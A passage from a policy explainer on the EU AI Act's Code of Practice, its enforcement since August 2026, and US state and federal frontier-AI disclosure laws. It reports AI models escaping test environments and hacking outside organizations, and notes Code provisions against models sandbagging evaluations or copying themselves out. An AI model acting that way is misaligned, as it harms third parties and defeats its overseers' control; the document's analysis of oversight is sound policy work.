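The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must then notify the Commission, and it may argue that its model does not belong in this class. The Commission can also designate a model itself. An alert from its scientific panel of outside experts can prompt this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The law has no revenue test, so a startup that trains a large enough model has the same basic duties as Google.

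The 10^25 threshold may soon cover far more models than intended. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it or give companies a fast way to contest the presumption.

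The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

### Who signed the Code, and what signing is worth

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which took nine months and several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and researchers. Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Samwald, Schaake and Bengio chaired its drafting, and Bengio had supported SB 1047 in California.

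A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. However, the Commission still enforces the Act against signatories.

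A company that doesn't sign the code must prove compliance through the Act's "alternative adequate means". For example, it could use its own method of deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the method satisfies Article 55. This leaves more room for disagreement than following the code, which the Commission has already accepted.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list, although they have the same duties if they offer their models in the EU.

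Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter, which has the most demanding measures, but not the other two, which mostly concern paperwork and training data. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly damage innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit. Article 55, for example, requires a company to evaluate its model but not to bring in outside evaluators, which the Code usually requires. Meta must still comply with Article 55, and it now has to justify whatever measures it uses in place of the Code's.

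### From the framework to the release decision

A signatory to the safety chapter must first write a safety framework, much as a large developer must under California's SB 53. The Code requires this framework to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. The company must divide the main risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have already reached, so the AI Office gets some warning.

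The company must review the framework at least once a year while its model is on the market, and sooner if there is reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The review must record every time the company failed to follow the framework, and why. The Code does not clearly require the company to send this review to the AI Office, so officials may have to ask for it.

The next step is to identify the risks. Every signatory must consider four:

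- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for other risks, such as those to infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

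The company then analyzes each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Careless testers can easily underestimate a model, so the Code requires testers to draw out its abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against a model that performs badly on purpose. It suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. The estimates of likelihood and severity can be as rough as a label such as "moderate".

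The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they are. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or withdraw the model. SB 53 does not require companies to stop if they find the risks unacceptable.

Under the Code, the company still chooses its criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to the AI Office and leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. Suppose a company's framework let the chief executive release a model that helps users make nerve agents, as long as he or she signed a memo. That framework might satisfy SB 53, but it would be very hard to justify under the Code because a signature doesn't make the risk acceptable.

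The safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them, for instance by fine-tuning the model or tricking it with prompts. For security, the company must plan for attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also plan for insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code doesn't explicitly require protection against attackers with far larger budgets, such as government intelligence services.

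These security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable model. The exemption will cover more models as open ones improve.

### Model Reports and outside evaluators

A signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It must also include all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The examples let officials see some of the evidence for themselves. If a company reported that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, officials might find that many of the supposed refusals contained useful instructions.

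A company must send the AI Office the report by the day it releases the model, although the office can let a company acting in good faith send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless little has changed. The office does not have to approve the report, so a company can release the model before any official has read it.

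Independent outsiders must usually evaluate the model as well. The Code excludes evaluators who depend on the company financially, which addresses the main worry about paid auditors. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception could matter a great deal while few qualified evaluators exist. A company that uses it must treat its own conclusions as less certain.

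After releasing a model, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules and publish what they find.

The Code gives employees weaker protection. It mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as an example of a healthy company culture, and its drafters called for better legal protection for them.

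### Deadlines for serious incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on what the model helped to cause:

| Result | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

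The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These rules cover much more than California's. A company whose model weights are stolen has five days to tell the AI Office, even if nobody has been hurt. It would have to report a criminal attack on a power grid that caused $600 million in damage within two days if the disruption was serious and irreversible. SB 53 probably does not cover such an attack.

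A company could argue that the five-day rule does not cover a cybersecurity breach with no serious consequences. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not separately list cybersecurity breaches. The Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

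### What the public sees

Most of the information goes to the regulator alone:

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, within five business days of its approval | A summary, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text, except where national security law requires redactions | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious-incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |
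| Records of tests, safeguards and key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training data, under Article 53 | Yes | Yes |

The condition on public summaries gives companies considerable discretion. A company could claim that publishing its framework would not reduce risk, and the public would not see the framework unless the AI Office disagreed. California requires publication without this condition, so Europeans may learn more about a company's safety practices from the documents it publishes for California.

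### More than a disclosure regime

The public learns less under the European rules than under the American ones. But the European rules cover more than disclosure, because Article 55 requires a company to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them.

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen, reports this accurately, and releases the model without safeguards. In California, this could be lawful if the company's own framework allowed it. In the EU, the company would have broken the AI Act by failing to mitigate the risk.

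According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can respond to such a release by demanding information, obtaining access to the model for testing, requiring safeguards, and requesting that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act allows a fine for ignoring such a request. Refusing to provide information can also bring a fine on its own, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

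Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The weakness of the European approach is that neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. The Code leaves each company to propose its own criteria. A company that sincerely considers a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe acceptable has complied with the Code's procedure, and the AI Office would have to show that the company's justification was inadequate. American governors avoided a similar argument over "unreasonable risk". In Europe, a specialist regulator with access to the full evidence would decide the question first, and the EU's courts could review its decision.

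Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office has enough people to challenge a company's reasoning. The Code's drafters wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. In June 2026, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. Each major developer can assign more than 36 people to a single model.

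### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to a new model that spring, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU would ensure it got access if needed once the AI Office had its powers, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

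In July, before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organizations during testing. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies by the end of July.

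Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. If Benifei was right, OpenAI either published the post before the deadline, missed the deadline, or did not think the rule applied.

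The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and those whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for businesses that build on these models.

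The Commission began to speak more bluntly in September, when Regnier told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

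In early December, the Commission's spokesperson said that it had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. Four months after its powers began, the AI Office had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

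Any case against the two companies would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. Several lawyers have doubted that the Act covers the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

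The Code partly supports the Commission's case, because signatories promised to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and it would be odd to fine a signatory for conduct that was lawful for Meta, which did not sign. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the escapes revealed poor risk management for models already on sale.

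The EU's simplification package, known as the AI Omnibus, did not delay any of this, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date. The package did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

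### Compensation for people harmed by AI

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate people harmed by AI. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to sue. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew the text later that year. Each of the 27 member states therefore still applies its own law to negligence claims.

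The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

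If criminals used a defective AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient was injured because treatment was delayed, the patient could sue the developer under the directive. The criminals' involvement would not reduce the developer's liability if the defect also contributed to the injury. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital would need a negligence or contract claim to recover its own losses.

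Under the directive, safety documents could become evidence in lawsuits, although they were not written for that purpose. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That evidence might include the full Model Report, which until then only the AI Office had seen. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

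A court must make the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Whether Article 55 counts as such a requirement is unsettled. If it does, failing to mitigate a known risk could both expose a company to a fine from the Commission and make its victims' cases much easier to prove. Products on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

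## Who supported and who opposed the disclosure laws

SB 53 met much less public opposition in 2025 than SB 1047 had in 2024. One leading AI company endorsed it, the others mostly avoided campaigning against it in their own names, and some prominent critics of SB 1047 came to support it. The companies and investors who disliked state regulation put more of their effort into Washington, where Congress and the White House tried several times to override state AI laws.

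### Positions on SB 53

On 11 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed every organization that had registered a position on the bill. The main names were:

| Position | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Support | Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action (the sponsors); Anthropic; the California Federation of Labor Unions; SEIU California; Future of Life Institute; Redwood Research; Common Sense Media; the University of California |
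| Oppose unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce; Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); TechNet; Insights Association |
| Oppose | Chamber of Progress; Silicon Valley Leadership Group; Consumer Technology Association; Business Software Association; Los Angeles County Business Federation |
| No registered position | OpenAI; Google; Meta; Microsoft; Andreessen Horowitz |

A group that opposes a bill "unless amended" is offering to drop its opposition if the bill is changed. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions since the 5 September amendments.

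More than 50 organizations supported SB 53. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued in July 2025 that it would create a "level playing field" by writing into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The Transparency Coalition, whose founders thought lobbying had ruined SB 1047, still supported SB 53, although it was weaker.

Unions and the University of California also had a stake in another part of the bill. SB 53 included plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster first proposed in SB 1047, and gave labour organizations three of the 14 seats on the group that would design it. The university would host the cluster if possible. The committee did not record why each group supported the bill, so it is hard to know how much CalCompute influenced their support.

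Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list. In its letter to the legislature, the company wrote that AI safety is ideally a federal matter, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Its main argument was that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals.

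This is a good argument for a rule that applies to everyone, but the rule also suited Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and long system cards. The law would cost it little and would stop competitors from saving money by publishing less. But SB 53 sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, so a rival could still gain an advantage by publishing a framework that promises less.

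OpenAI registered no position on SB 53, but it did try to influence California's rules. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer described this as a free pass for companies that met looser rules. That description fits a federal agreement, which could contain almost anything, but it fits the EU Code less well, because the Code demands more of a company's conduct than SB 53 does. Accepting the Code would still have left Californians with less information, because it lets companies send their full frameworks to regulators without publishing them.

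Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that the company cared much about harmonizing rules, since it had never set out coherent principles for a federal law. OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted, because the enacted law lets developers meet the incident-reporting requirement through equivalent federal rules. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law a year later, after its models had broken into another company's systems.

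Google, Meta and Microsoft were not on the list either. A large company can avoid public criticism by letting a trade association object for it, and both Google and Meta belong to CCIA. Companies could also object in private, and according to Transformer, opponents mostly complained in Wiener's office, whereas in 2024 they had published opinion articles. In 2024 they had warned about liability and, misleadingly, about prison for developers, but a year later they complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

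### What the trade associations wanted changed

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote a joint letter that is the most detailed statement of the industry's objections. Apart from the size of the penalties, they had four main complaints:

- The law should depend on how risky a model is and not on how large its developer is. The letter gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a smaller developer with a powerful model.
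- A developer should have no duties for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified.
- Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use were unnecessary, and could help criminals or foreign governments if they leaked from the state's emergency office.
- Companies should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and more flexibility than a fixed 15 days for reporting incidents.

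Newsom's own working group had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, which supports the first complaint. The letter also repeated the group's warning that such thresholds can cover big companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. But SB 53 avoids that problem because it applies only to companies that train frontier models.

The request for 60 days makes sense for a missing web page, but much less sense for a company that releases a model without running a test it promised, because running the test two months later doesn't undo the release.

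The free-market R Street Institute made similar points after the law passed, warning in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 lets companies redact both, so the remaining burden is mostly deciding what to redact and explaining why.

### The RAISE Act and campaign money

New York's bill was harder for industry to accept because the version that passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein and the policy writer Dean Ball criticized state laws of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, defended them, arguing that if such bills failed, the likely result would be a worse law or no law, and that either would be very bad when the aim is to prevent mass casualties.

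Governor Hochul removed the RAISE Act's release ban before the law took effect. When she signed the act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it while continuing to ask for a federal law, TechCrunch reported.

Investors were more hostile. In August 2025 two super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, formed to oppose AI regulation. Meta funded one, Meta California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favored AI regulation and backed Bores.

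OpenAI could therefore welcome a law while Greg Brockman, one of its founders, helped pay for a campaign against the legislator who wrote it. Brockman's donations were his own, not the company's. The two positions are compatible if the campaign was meant to discourage other legislators from proposing stricter laws.

### Why people with different views of the danger agreed on disclosure

Dean Ball had been one of the best-known critics of SB 1047. Within weeks of the veto, he published a proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AI might soon become catastrophically dangerous. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, they suggested that companies publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. No regulator would have to approve them, but scientists and the public would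 read them and point out mistakes.

Ball could oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53 because a disclosure law requires a company to explain its reasoning but does not require an official to agree with it. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough. In September 2025, Ball told Transformer that SB 53 would not address most Americans' worries about AI, but that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

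Ball and Kokotajlo also called whistleblower protections essential and thought those in SB 1047 were close to ideal, although Ball was a leading critic of the bill. SB 53, which was later enacted, dropped those protections for contractors and for employees who don't work on critical risks.

The argument for why both pessimists and sceptics about AI risk could support disclosure laws is that disclosure costs little if the danger is small and provides useful evidence if it is large. But the laws may still not be worth their cost to someone who thinks the risk is very low. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they cost the whole industry $20 million a year. A pessimist who sees a 10% chance each year of an AI disaster costing $10 billion expects to lose an average of $1 billion a year, so the laws are worth having if they reduce the risk by at least a fiftieth. A sceptic who puts the chance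 at 0.1% expects to lose $10 million a year, so the laws would not be worth their cost even if they removed the risk completely.

The sceptic therefore needs other reasons to agree. The true cost may be much lower than $20 million, since most of the companies already publish frameworks and system cards. The evidence might also show that the danger is exaggerated, which would help the sceptic argue against the next bill like SB 1047. The pessimist expects the same evidence to support a stricter law, so they can agree on disclosure partly because each expects the evidence to support their own view.

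Groups that rarely agree about regulation have supported disclosure. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's study of the three state laws. The study calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments.

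*Radical Optionality* starts from the premise that AI may soon change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If so, almost anything a government can do to make a good outcome more likely is justified. The paper still lists reporting and transparency requirements among the first steps to take, because they increase a government's ability to regulate without creating significant barriers to innovation.

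Disclosure also attracted some Republicans. The Carnegie Endowment (July 2025) compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a bill from Sarah Lightner, a Republican in Michigan's House of Representatives, and noted that all three had dropped SB 1047's liability provisions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus among state bills.

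The agreement depends on disclosure staying cheap and still producing evidence. Independent audits and broader incident reporting would give lawmakers more evidence, but they would also cost more and be harder for sceptics to accept. California's legislature removed the audits from SB 53 and narrowed the kinds of incident that companies must report.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics fear that disclosure laws protect the largest companies from competition, because a company with thousands of employees can easily hire people to write frameworks and a startup may not be able to. This is a serious problem for many regulations, but less so for these laws, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The joint letter in California made the opposite complaint, that the bill's requirements for smaller developers were too light. A legislature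 can't easily satisfy both complaints, since extending the duties to small companies would increase their burden.

Another objection is that disclosure laws compel companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts usually allow the government to require factual disclosures from businesses. But in 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that its estimate of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. California could reply that most of what SB 53 requires is factual, such as which tests a company ran, and that each company chooses what to put in its own framework.

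Safety advocates object that disclosure may take the place of real safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that a federal law should go beyond SB 53 by requiring developers to use safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also wanted federal agencies to set minimum standards, because it doubted that legislators could keep a law like SB 53 up to date.

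One concern is that politicians will pass a disclosure law, declare the problem solved and move on. That did not happen in California, where Newsom proposed baseline safety standards about a year after signing SB 53. But he did so after AI agents had hacked several companies, and it is hard to say whether he would have acted without those break-ins. Press reports and the companies' own disclosures did more to reveal them than SB 53's confidential reporting system.

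Some critics think these laws regulate the wrong companies, or at least too few of them. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell 2026), also from AEI, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. A hospital or an electricity company can protect itself against attacks in ways that OpenAI can't. That is a reason to add rules for those industries, but it doesn't remove the need for information that only the developers have.

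### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 U.S. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Supporters wanted to spare companies from following different rules in every state. According to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of that year, the vast majority of them in the states.

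Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the ban an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry". But Trahan (2025) conceded that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, businesses and consumers. She objected that the ban would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the ban from the bill. Eight days later, Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 and presented them as building on that vote.

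Republican leaders tried again in November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, circulating new language to do so (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). By then SB 53 had become a particular target in Washington, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the money in a federal broadband program.

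An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress, or a rule from a federal agency that Congress has authorized to issue it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this argument against each of the administration's moves. The task force can only ask a judge to strike down a state law.

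One possible argument against the state laws rests on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states and which courts have read as limiting what states can do on their own. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that some state proposals would impose large costs on developers in other states for unclear local benefits. A 2023 Supreme Court ruling weakens this argument. The Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. Publishing a safety framework probably costs an AI company much less than rebuilding barns cost those farmers.

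In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI act while under federal pressure, before any judgment in court. The act regulated AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the people affected. In EPIC's view, it removed many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado lawmakers had been arguing about the act since it passed, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the change.

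Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few of them regulate frontier developers, so his estimate would be a poor guide to the cost of SB 53 even if it were correct.

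### The bill in Congress

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft federal law that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Its central clause, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated models once they were in use. The draft would probably have blocked SB 53's rules on frameworks and internal use, but California could have argued that reports published at a model's release concerned deployment and so were still allowed. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

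Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte rewrote the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. The new version would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Obernolte presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

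The narrower clause won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because it leaves states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing, according to Rep. Lori Trahan. But the three areas the clause still covers are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the rewrite protected most state AI laws much better than it did the frontier laws. The word "new" might save existing duties, though companies would surely dispute that in court.

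In return, the bill offers federal audits. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, explains that every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. A large developer would also have to hire an outside auditor to certify that it follows its own framework. A licensed verification organization would judge whether the very largest developers' safety practices are adequate. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone outside the company to make that judgement.

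Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements, in comments collected by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects to the bill's preemption clause and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers. ARI also argues, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that states should keep their full authority until Congress has passed and put into practice a strong law.

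On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a further revision, which would replace the clause with "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, and the federal law would override weaker ones. The full text was still unpublished ten days later. Reporting deadlines would be easy to compare, because 72 hours is clearly stricter than 15 days, but it would be harder to decide whether a state's detailed public framework protects people more than a federal audit whose results stay private.

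The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a federal floor more likely than a complete override of state laws. A floor would disappoint people who mainly want one set of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute about Senator Maria Cantwell's separate proposal, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law can help consumers and industry only if it replaces the state laws.

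### The companies' own proposals and the White House Accord

By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026). ARI wrote that the Trump administration was by then regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. This gave the companies a practical reason to want a statute, since they might well prefer even a demanding law to unexplained refusals.

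OpenAI's plan includes evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that readers can compare across companies, and a stronger federal testing centre. A review for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the plan's duties have to be carried out in sequence, and that the most important ones depend on steps the plan doesn't mention. For example, nobody can usefully compare two companies' reports until someone decides how both should measure the same risk.

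Anthropic drafted a bill and was circulating it in Congress before Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

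The leaked bill was stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because California's law gives the state no express power to block a model. But proof of imminent catastrophe is a very high standard for an unreleased model. The leak also made Anthropic's position look less generous than it had in 2025, when the company supported a state law because the federal government was moving too slowly. Both positions are consistent with its stated preference for federal rules, so the dispute is mainly about how strong those rules should be before they replace state laws.

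While Congress debated, President Trump and company leaders signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

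The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors should apply. Even so, the accord could produce audits a year before Illinois requires them. Missing the accord's deadline would break a company's promise but would not in itself be illegal.

### What federal law has preempted so far

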